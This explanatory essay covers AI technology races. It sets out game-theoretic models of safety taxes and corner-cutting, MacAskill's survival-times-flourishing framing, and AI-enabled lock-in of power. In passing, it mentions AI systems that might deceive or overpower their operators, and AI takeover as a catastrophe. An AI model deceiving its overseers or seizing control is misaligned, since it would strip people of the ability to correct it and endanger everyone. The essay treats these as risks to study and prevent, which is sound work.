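# Avoiding catastrophe versus securing the best outcome as priorities in technology races

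## Two aims for safety effort in a technology race

In a technology race, each developer or state gains by being first and can go faster by taking less care. People working on safety rarely have the time or money for everything that might help, so they have to choose what to prioritize. One aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of nearly all the value the future could have had. The other is to secure a future close to the best that people could achieve. Much safety work helps with both, but often with one far more than the other.

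Suppose a foundation has ten million dollars to spend in one year, while companies and governments race to build advanced AI. One group of applicants wants to test whether the next generation of systems would deceive or overpower the people running them, and to build controls that would stop such a system. Success would mean preventing a disaster. Another group wants to win support for rules that keep any person or faction from using advanced AI to seize a country, and to work out what values such systems should have. Its success might hardly change the chance of disaster, but it would make the future better if disaster is avoided. The foundation cannot pay for both in full. A safety team inside an AI company faces much the same choice when it divides its staff hours.

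### The prize for being first and the price of care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race and notes that it also fits other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever reaches the goal first. In the model, there is a prize for finishing first, and competitors can gain speed by skimping on precautions. Competition is less dangerous when either condition is missing. For example, two firms can compete hard over a better battery without endangering anyone if careful engineering doesn't slow them down, or if the second firm to market does nearly as well as the first.

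*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) measures the first-mover advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. In its model, a state can end up with a safe win, a safe loss (the rival wins but there is no catastrophe) or a catastrophe that ruins everyone. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth as much if the first-mover advantage is 0, because the benefits spill over to the loser, and the winner takes everything if it is 1. The advantage depends on how hostile the rivals are and how quickly a technical lead turns into military power. Nobody knows how large it is for advanced AI, and some researchers dispute that it would be decisive.

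The second ingredient is the safety tax, which is the speed, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, credit the term to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and define it as the extra cost of deploying an AI system that shares human values over an equivalent one that does not. Jan Leike's post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* breaks that cost into parts:

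- A performance tax makes the finished system worse at something customers want. If a safer model always needs two attempts to match what the untreated model does in one, Leike counts a tax of 100 percent.
- A development tax is the staff time, computing and human feedback that go into the safety work. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess was 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
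- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. It was about nine months for GPT-3, and about three by the time Leike wrote, because OpenAI could reuse data and code.

Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. This is the usual reason for doubting that developers in a race will keep high-tax precautions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly says that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when its tax is low.

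The tax can vary, however. Jensen and colleagues allow it to be zero or negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but crashed. Researchers can also reduce it. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training made reasoning models (AI systems that work through a problem in steps before answering) less accurate on three benchmarks, and that the training data that did more to restore safe behaviour also reduced accuracy more. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since effectively eliminated this loss in models of 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. At each training step, their method compares the adjustment that would make the model safer with the one that would make it reason better. When the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that would impair reasoning.

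That result concerns only teaching models to recognise and refuse harmful requests, not spending six more months on tests or deciding not to build the next system yet. In a race, those precautions may be the ones that set a developer back most. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes a different way to save money, which is to use costly, very safe AI agents only for the less than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent costs ten times as much and handles one task in a hundred, the total cost rises by only 9 percent. The saving depends on identifying the dangerous tasks in advance, which may be the hardest part.

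### Equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

Whether a developer accepts the safety tax depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, and game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. Its central idea is equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who each prefer a different coffee shop but care more about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would want to leave alone. Finding the equilibria shows which outcomes are stable, but not which one the friends will reach or whether it is a good one.

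The prisoner's dilemma is a game whose only equilibrium is bad for both players. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a deal under which confessing is better for that prisoner whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. A technology race can have the same structure. Suppose two developers get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, while a developer that races alone gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Each developer does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back.

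Whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, which people often don't check before calling it one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which a player earns more in each round by being unsafe. These per-round payoffs alone don't create a dilemma, because two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe ones only 1. The dilemma comes from risk that builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect a total of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by the chance that the accumulated risk does not wipe out their winnings. Two unsafe players therefore do worse than two safe ones only if that risk exceeds about 13 percent. Below that figure, players who care only about their own winnings do better if both are unsafe.

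In the coordination game that matters most for races, restraint is the best choice if the other side also holds back. Suppose that racing alone now brings the two developers in the earlier example a serious danger of a disaster that would hit the racer too, which lowers its payoff from 5 to 2. Holding back is now better against a rival that holds back (3 rather than 2), but racing is still better against a rival that races (1 rather than 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and each side's doubt about the other can keep them from mutual restraint, the better of the two. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but may each be tempted to chase a hare. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios about AI risk, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as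 a stag hunt. The same rivalry can change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as the perceived danger grows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a middle range of risk in which racing and pacing (developing the most advanced systems no faster than safety work advances) are both equilibria.

### Four bands of outcome

Those games represent each player's outcome as a single number. Sorting the possible futures by how much value they contain helps in deciding where safety effort should go.

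| Band | Value | What such a future might look like | Safety work aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than extinction | Below zero | Vast numbers of beings suffer, with too little good to make up for it | Keeping AI systems from threatening or inflicting mass suffering |
| Catastrophe | About zero | Humanity dies out, or an AI with worthless goals takes over for good | Research on AI control and alignment; protective equipment against engineered pandemics |
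| Mediocre survival | Above zero, but well short of what was achievable | A dictator holds power permanently, or a comfortable society wastes most of its opportunities | Preventing AI-assisted coups; writing expiry dates into major treaties |
| Near-best | Most of what was achievable | People reflect carefully on what is worth doing, and largely do it | Choosing good values for AI systems; rules for sharing out resources in space; rights for digital minds |

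The cut-off points come mainly from *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, written partly with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell. MacAskill and Trammell set 100 percent at the value of a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might turn out, and they count a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill reserve "near-best" for futures with at least 90 percent of the top value and call anything above 50 percent "mostly great". The looser sense in the table is enough for most purposes.

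Even a future in the "mediocre" band might be wonderful to live in by present standards. MacAskill claims that a society like ours, free of its most glaring flaws and rich in what people now want, could still fall radically short of the best that was feasible. Readers who doubt this will put far more futures in the top band, and that disagreement matters a great deal for what safety workers should do.

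MacAskill and Trammell also accept that their scheme counts some AI takeovers and human coups as catastrophes and others as poor forms of survival, depending on how much value is left. Safety work can also span these categories. Training an AI system to obey its operator reliably helps prevent the system from taking over but doesn't protect against an operator who wants to be a dictator.

### Expected value as a product

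MacAskill and Trammell reduce the bands to a short formula. Let S be the survival probability, the chance that catastrophe is avoided. Let F, for flourishing, be the expected value of the future if catastrophe is avoided, as a share of the best achievable value. Catastrophe contributes roughly nothing, so the expected value of the future is

V = S × F + (1 − S) × 0 = S × F.

With S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, V is 0.08. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80 percent, and the expected value is 8 percent of what the world might have achieved. These inputs are illustrative and serve below as a common starting point. MacAskill describes figures like these as close to his own views. Someone who thinks AI takeover more likely than not would choose a much lower S, and someone who expects survivors to reach a near-best outcome would choose a much higher F.

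Because V is the probability of survival multiplied by the expected value of the future if people survive, a given increase in either factor raises V more when the other is higher.

Futures worse than extinction do not count as catastrophes in this scheme, because their value is well below zero rather than close to it. Instead, they enter the average F as negative numbers. If one surviving future in twenty were as bad as the best future is good, the other nineteen would have to average about 0.16 to keep F at 0.1. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive overall. If it were negative, raising S would lower the expected value of the future. Anyone who gives very heavy weight to suffering would therefore need to examine that assumption before accepting that survival comes first.

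V also covers only the long run. MacAskill and Trammell set aside value before 2100 as a separate term because they think almost everything at stake comes later. The deaths of people now alive therefore barely affect V, although they are the main reason most people want to avoid a catastrophe. MacAskill acknowledges that obligations to the present generation generally favour work on survival.

The formula splits the foundation's choice about its ten million dollars into three questions. The first is how much value is at stake in avoiding catastrophe and in securing the best outcome. Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, tells people to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and Forethought's *Against Maxipok* disputes it. The second is how much a year of work can change S or F. MacAskill thinks F has more room to rise than S, but he regards the difficulty of raising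 it as the strongest argument against his own position. The third is what rivals will agree to. No single developer in a race controls S or F, and one that devotes much of its time and money to safety may only give the lead to a competitor that doesn't.

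## How racing raises the chance of catastrophe

A developer that fears losing the lead has a reason to take less care, and if it wins, the result affects everyone. Armstrong and colleagues modeled this problem as a small game in which racing lowers the survival probability S, even though every team understands the danger and none wants a disaster.

### Trading safety for speed

In the game, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner builds an AI.

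A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at v = 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity in this sense also depends on how much a state loses by coming second, so it doesn't require hatred. Even bitter rivals would probably cut few corners to build a next-generation fighter jet first, because coming second would lose them little.

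Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, both at a safety level of 0.5. If one of them cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 to it, since half of all wins avoid disaster and losing is worth nothing, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level. This is the equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. In general, the equilibrium level of safety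 is s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ/(en) is greater than 1.

Both teams are worse off when they take fewer precautions. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both took every precaution, but half of those wins now end in disaster, so each team's expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

Applying the paper's formulas to four different races gives these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
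|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time anyway, so it has less to lose by making its wins riskier. Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column, because losing to a careful rival is then less bad. Doubling µ also helps, because winning then depends more on differences in ability and less on cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ, so they put more hope in reducing enmity and persuading teams to merge.

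Adding teams to a race sometimes lowers the risk of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones cut corners. The winner is then likely to be reckless only if every team is weak, which happens less often with five teams than with two. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formulas give a 3 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Adding teams has this effect only when ability matters far more than haste.

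The assumption that only the winner's care matters probably understates the risk in real races, where each side runs dangerous tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues model the loser's precautions as affecting the risk too. Precautions then slow a team down, but it gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer. When both sides' care counts equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither side knows its capability, the equilibrium level of safety can fall by half.

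### What rivals know about each other

The first column of the table is the safest in all four races. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising and warned that the danger grows as teams learn more about capabilities, including their own.

When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, e = 1, and it chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team will overtake it by dropping to just under 0.3, because a nearly 30 percent chance of a safe win is better than a loss worth nothing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2. A close race that everyone can see is therefore very dangerous, while a leader that is visibly far ahead can be careful and still win.

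Public knowledge thus calms some races and inflames others. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the balance depends on something the first model holds fixed, which is how surely the higher score wins. They add luck. If the two sides' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first side wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With m = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning. With m = 6 it gives 65 percent, and with m = 50 it gives 99 percent. As m grows without limit, the formula turns into the Armstrong model, in which the smallest lead settles everything.

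Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning by more. It also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example with two states and high enmity, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. If luck plays a large part, a state that sees its rival close behind gains little by cutting corners, while one that sees it has no chance stops taking desperate risks. The two papers therefore agree more than their main findings suggest. Both find that states take the least risk when they don't know their own capability. The first also contains cases in which public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, such as the third race in the table, where enmity is only 0.5.

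Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States couldn't check, assumed it was losing and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead, and it pushed the United States to revive a neglected satellite programme and launch within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

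Four or five chosen cases can't test a theory, and the missile case only partly fits this one. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after it knew it was ahead, so fear of a hidden Soviet lead can't explain most of the build-up.

The history of the atomic bomb supports a different part of the argument, that decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942, the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and secrecy and spending had grown. If AI follows the same course, publishing what each developer's systems can do would help early in the race but could do harm near the end.

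### RAND's game between two countries

In these models, teams choose how careful to be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, uses a simpler model. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all economically and militarily important mental work. Each must either keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by taking resources away from reducing risk.

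The first country to get AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x of coming first, with x below one half. If both or neither accelerate, each has an even chance. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the expected payoffs to one country are as follows.

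| Its own choice, then its rival's | Expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate, baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline, accelerate | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerate, accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with 5 although they could have had 6. When c is 3, it is a coordination game, because a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too. The type of game depends on whether the expected gain in position from accelerating alone, which is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 2 in this example, is larger than c.

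Both countries accelerating is an equilibrium in either case, however large the cost c is. Once one country has accelerated, both bear the cost, so the other can't avoid the danger by holding back and would only lose its even chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues conclude that awareness of the danger isn't enough, and that each country also needs a way to verify that the other is holding back.

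This result depends on assuming that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Suppose instead that each country loses 3 if one accelerates and 6 if both do. A country whose rival has accelerated would then get 1 by holding back and 0 by joining in. Restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the dilemma would disappear. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed danger among the assumptions that later work might change. It may be the most important one for AI, since two hurried projects plausibly offer more chances for a disaster than one.

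### When the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the point about an accelerating rival further. In this model, two states are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI now or let the other do so. Let R be the value of a working AGI to whoever deploys it first, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and D the harm that each side suffers if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

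- deploying first: πR − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected harm, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so the size of the disaster does not affect the choice. Deploying first is better whenever πR is greater than I.

If R = 100, I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 1,000, a state that deploys can expect −130, and one that lets its rival deploy can expect −200. Each therefore prefers to go first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. With the other values unchanged, a state will rush to deploy once R exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only once R exceeds 262.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If D doubles to 2,000, the upper figure rises to 512.5 and the lower one stays the same, so a worse disaster widens the range in which states deploy against their own interests.

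Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons give it a stronger reason to wait. In the AGI race Tan describes, a state that waits is exposed to the same disaster as the state that deploys.

The algebra is correct, but several strong assumptions produce the result:

- If one state waits, the other deploys at that same moment.
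- The rival's system is exactly as likely to be safe as one's own.
- A disaster harms both sides equally.
- The loser gets almost none of the prize.

This result depends mostly on the first assumption. Suppose instead that a state thinks its rival might wait if it does. With the original numbers, deploying is then the better choice only if the state thinks the rival is more than 65 percent likely to deploy anyway. If D doubles, that threshold rises to about 83 percent, so a larger disaster again does more to deter deployment.

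Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues' game describes the decision before a race starts, while Tan's own describes a race under way, when each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. Some leaders may think this way, but better information could change their beliefs. Tan accepts this when discussing verification. If monitoring shows that a rival is far from able to deploy, the leader can stop and weigh the danger properly. If it shows that the rival is nearly ready, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about public knowledge in close, decisive races.

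Dropping the second assumption can make matters worse. Suppose each developer thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. With D = 1,000, going first seems to prevent an expected harm of 100, which is more than the 70 the developer expects to gain from the prize after costs. Tan calls this perceived benefit the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the developers most afraid of a disaster have the strongest reason to race. A developer does some good by winning if its system really is safer, but two rivals can't both be right that theirs is the safer one.

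Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would do little to slow the race, because it would raise estimates of D without changing who gets the prize. Such a disaster might slow the race if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers put up money that they would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system. In the model, the penalty would have to be 2D to make a developer as cautious as it should be, because two parties suffer the harm. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller sum would still help. Sharing the prize would weaken the motive to go first.

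In other models, fear of disaster has more influence. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms tied in the race pause if their systems are not too far ahead of safety. Roussel and colleagues explore how self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

### Do the racers want to slow down?

All these models assume that the players know the danger and treat it as a reason not to race. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks this assumption is wrong for AI. He said so in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025.

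He thinks too many of the players in AI don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and some may not care. He therefore thinks almost none of the risk from AI is explained by a race in which everyone would rather go slowly and speeds up only to keep pace. If Anthropic dropped out, he expects that its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly. He concludes that a safety-minded company that races is not like someone who litters because everyone else does, since its restraint would not lead others to hold back.

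The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the usual picture might have been truer around 2019 to 2021, when a few companies with worried leaders dominated the field. Karnofsky partly agreed, but thought that even then a withdrawal would have caused only a moderate slowdown. Wiblin also asked whether company leaders might be more worried in private than in public. Karnofsky said he would be embarrassed if it turned out that everyone secretly was. He is well placed to know what people in the industry say to one another. But according to the interview, he also has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his marriage to its president, and his conclusion supports the company's strategy of staying at the frontier.

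The RAND game can represent the situation he describes if one country believes that c is 0 and the other believes that c is 3. The first country always accelerates, because it expects 8 rather than 6 if the other holds back, and 6 rather than 4 if the other accelerates. It doesn't regret the result, because it expects 6 from both mutual acceleration and mutual restraint. Since the first country accelerates, the worried country does too, expecting 3 from accelerating and 1 from holding back. Only the worried country wishes that both had held back. Better communication would help only if it changed the first country's mind about the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such differences in perception.

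But Karnofsky's prediction about Anthropic leaving the race doesn't show that this account is correct. In a prisoner's dilemma, too, a player that holds back alone mostly gives its rival the lead. The two accounts differ over what the other companies would want if a rule bound them all, and we can't learn that from one company's withdrawal.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. When one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that applied to all three. This result is consistent with Karnofsky's view of lone withdrawals, even though the companies in the model fully believe in the danger.

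A binding rule, unlike a voluntary pause, doesn't need every company's support. Karnofsky himself says in the 80,000 Hours interview that high assurance of safety would require getting out of the race, with everyone following the same rules. His objection gives strong reasons to doubt that worried companies can slow the race by example and to avoid calling them defectors when they take part. But it is a much weaker reason to think that competition adds little danger. If he is right about his competitors, the Armstrong model may be too optimistic, since a team that underestimates the risk will take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

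### Races that unfold over time

In most of the games above, each player chooses once and the game ends. Real developers revise their plans every few months, learn from accidents and from one another, and can punish a rival that breaks an agreement.

In a model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, any of which may produce AGI. Until it arrives, they earn something from the AI they already have. With the earlier numbers and c = 1, which made the single game a prisoner's dilemma, a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round makes mutual restraint stable as long as holding back together earns each country at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be at least 1. Restraint is thus easier to sustain while AGI seems far off, but even a difference of 0.11 is hard to achieve in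 a market where the company with the best product tends to earn the most. Restraint is more likely if the countries can retaliate. If AGI is distant enough, the threat of permanent racing can keep both at the baseline pace, provided that they earn more per round when both hold back than when both race.

The gap between the leader and the laggard also changes over time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

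Gan models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger rises with how capable the systems are and how fast they improve, and it falls as safety researchers learn more. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. In the model, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. They would take 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interests, and the chance would be 4.1 percent.

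Gan took the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the top of a range that starts at 25 percent, not as a forecast. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the period does. The common rule would nearly halt capability research. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, delaying arrival from 18 months to 69 means cutting that research from 50 percent of the companies' computing power to about 0.06 percent.

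Even so, the model helps separate the causes of the danger. Companies race partly to win the prize and partly because each bears only some of the harm it risks. Gan removes these two causes one at a time, in both orders, and averages the results. The contest for the prize explains 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule when the starting risk is 75 percent, and 44 percent when it is 25 percent.

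If a rule made every company raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent, but companies did not slow down, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

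In this model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a close race can get worse when rivals know how far ahead one of them is. Publishing findings is different because it lets rivals catch up, which removes the reason to race. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign competitors can read what they publish.

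A slower race is safer only if people use the time well. When Gan removes safety learning and leaves only the danger from powerful systems in use, going slower makes a catastrophe more likely because the world is exposed to those systems for longer. Karnofsky would like AI development to slow down now, but thinks a slowdown ten years ago would have been worth less because safety researchers would not have done much with the extra time.

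## How racing worsens the futures in which people survive

Most of those models end when someone builds the technology and it either works or causes a disaster, so they don't cover what the winner does with it afterwards. But the haste that lowers S can also lower F, the expected value of the future if people avoid catastrophe. Competitors may choose goals for the power they bring, whether or not those goals are worth pursuing, and may make permanent decisions before anyone has thought them through. Power may go to whoever moved fastest, and protections that few people demand may be abandoned first.

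### Goals that help to win

Brian Tomasik argues in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* that an AI race pushes each team to build something that can win, even if the result is much worse than what the team ideally wants and ignores what everyone else wants. With more time, the teams could agree on a design that suits them all.

Tomasik gives no figures, but a simple example shows how large the loss could be even without a disaster. Suppose two evenly matched teams each have an ideal design, worth 1 to its builder and 0.2 to the other team. Each could also build a cruder design more quickly, worth 0.5 to its builder and 0.1 to the other team. If both teams race with crude designs, each can expect 0.3. If both had time to build their ideal designs, each could expect 0.6, and a compromise worth 0.8 to both would be better still.

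Tomasik, whose priority is to reduce suffering, thinks hurried developers are less likely to guard against "suffering subroutines", parts of a program that might feel something like pain. He concedes that extra time and wisdom don't help everyone. For example, if one Stone Age tribe wants to leave the Earth untouched and another wants to develop it, the first gets its way as long as neither learns how to develop it.

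The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the same pressure more generally, as a conflict between deliberation and competition. Deliberation means learning about the world, settling disagreements and finding out what we want. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. It pushes people to become the kind of people who can win a fight, to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first and to adopt the ideologies that spread best.

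One remedy would be to pause competition until people know what they want, but a full pause would have to stop all fighting and any economic development that might give someone an advantage later. Christiano therefore suggests decoupling deliberation from competition. For example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, could each give an AI system the job of earning money, fighting if necessary and keeping its owner safe. They could then take as long as they like to decide what they value before telling their AIs how to use what they have gained. This works only if the AIs reliably do what their owners intend, so research that prevents AI takeover could also raise F.

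Christiano sees two gaps in the plan. First, Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but talking also lets them manipulate each other, which gives each a reason to become smarter faster. Second, the balance of power may shift while they talk. Before either knows who will be stronger, both would gladly promise to treat the other with respect, but if their AIs compete at full speed while they deliberate slowly, the winner may be obvious before they have agreed on anything.

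Another objection is that competition also weeds out error. Christiano accepts this up to a point, since competition takes influence away from careless people and communities with badly mistaken beliefs. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked whether deliberation has progressed this far only because of competition. Dai argued that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or raise living standards. Without such pressure, standards might drift as fashions do.

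Dai expects bad deliberation to lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses 20 percent, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. He thinks competition might halve those mistakes but would do little about the rest, so on his figures it would save about 5 percent of the future's potential value. Shielding deliberation from competition is then worthwhile if unchecked competition would lose more than that by distorting people's values. Nobody can measure either quantity, but Christiano's proposal to keep milder contests, such as states competing to be good places to live, would preserve some of the benefit of competition with less distortion.

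### Permanent decisions made early

Bad goals do less damage if people can correct them later, but lock-in removes that chance. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. The world can still change after lock-in, but only along a narrower set of paths.

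MacAskill argues that several things have kept societies changing until now, and that advanced technology could stop each of them.

| What has kept societies changing | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Institutions drift away from their founders' intentions | An AGI enforces a constitution exactly as its founders meant it |
| Rulers die | Digital minds don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
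| New generations reject old values | Designers choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children |
| People change their minds | People alter their own brains or code to make a belief unshakeable |
| Inventions and natural disasters upset the existing order | Society discovers nearly everything it can, and predicts and manages most disasters |
| Rivals compete and conquer | One power dominates the world, or defence becomes so easy that conquest stops |

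A dominant government could train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then put it in charge of the police and the army. The government would store copies in several places so that no single accident could destroy the system. As the AGI learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that later versions still had the same aims. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

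Even a patient, united world could lock in bad values, but a race leaves less time to think before the tools for doing so arrive, and gives each side a reason to use them first. A government that expects its enemies to entrench themselves may think it reckless not to do the same. It may also have a good reason to want some of these tools, since widespread surveillance could help stop terrorists from making biological weapons.

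Christiano says one of his largest concerns about AI, once it reliably does what people intend, is that it could let people lock in a mistaken view. He thinks totalitarianism is only a small part of this problem. A democracy could also bind itself too early, as could a person who asks an AI to protect a belief from all future argument. He leans towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment. How long any such decision would last is a separate dispute.

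### Power for whoever moved fastest

A small lead may be enough to decide who makes these choices. With steady exponential growth, a country that is one month ahead stays ahead by the same ratio. MacAskill expects that AI that improves AI could make growth keep speeding up, which would widen the ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that each country's capability is proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of months until its growth peaks. When the leader is 12 months from its peak and its rival is 13 months from its own, the leader is 8 percent ahead. The leader is twice as capable as its rival one month before its peak, and 11 times as capable three days before.

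The leader doesn't need a plan for permanent rule at the start. A government that can secure its position for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before the technologies in the table exist.

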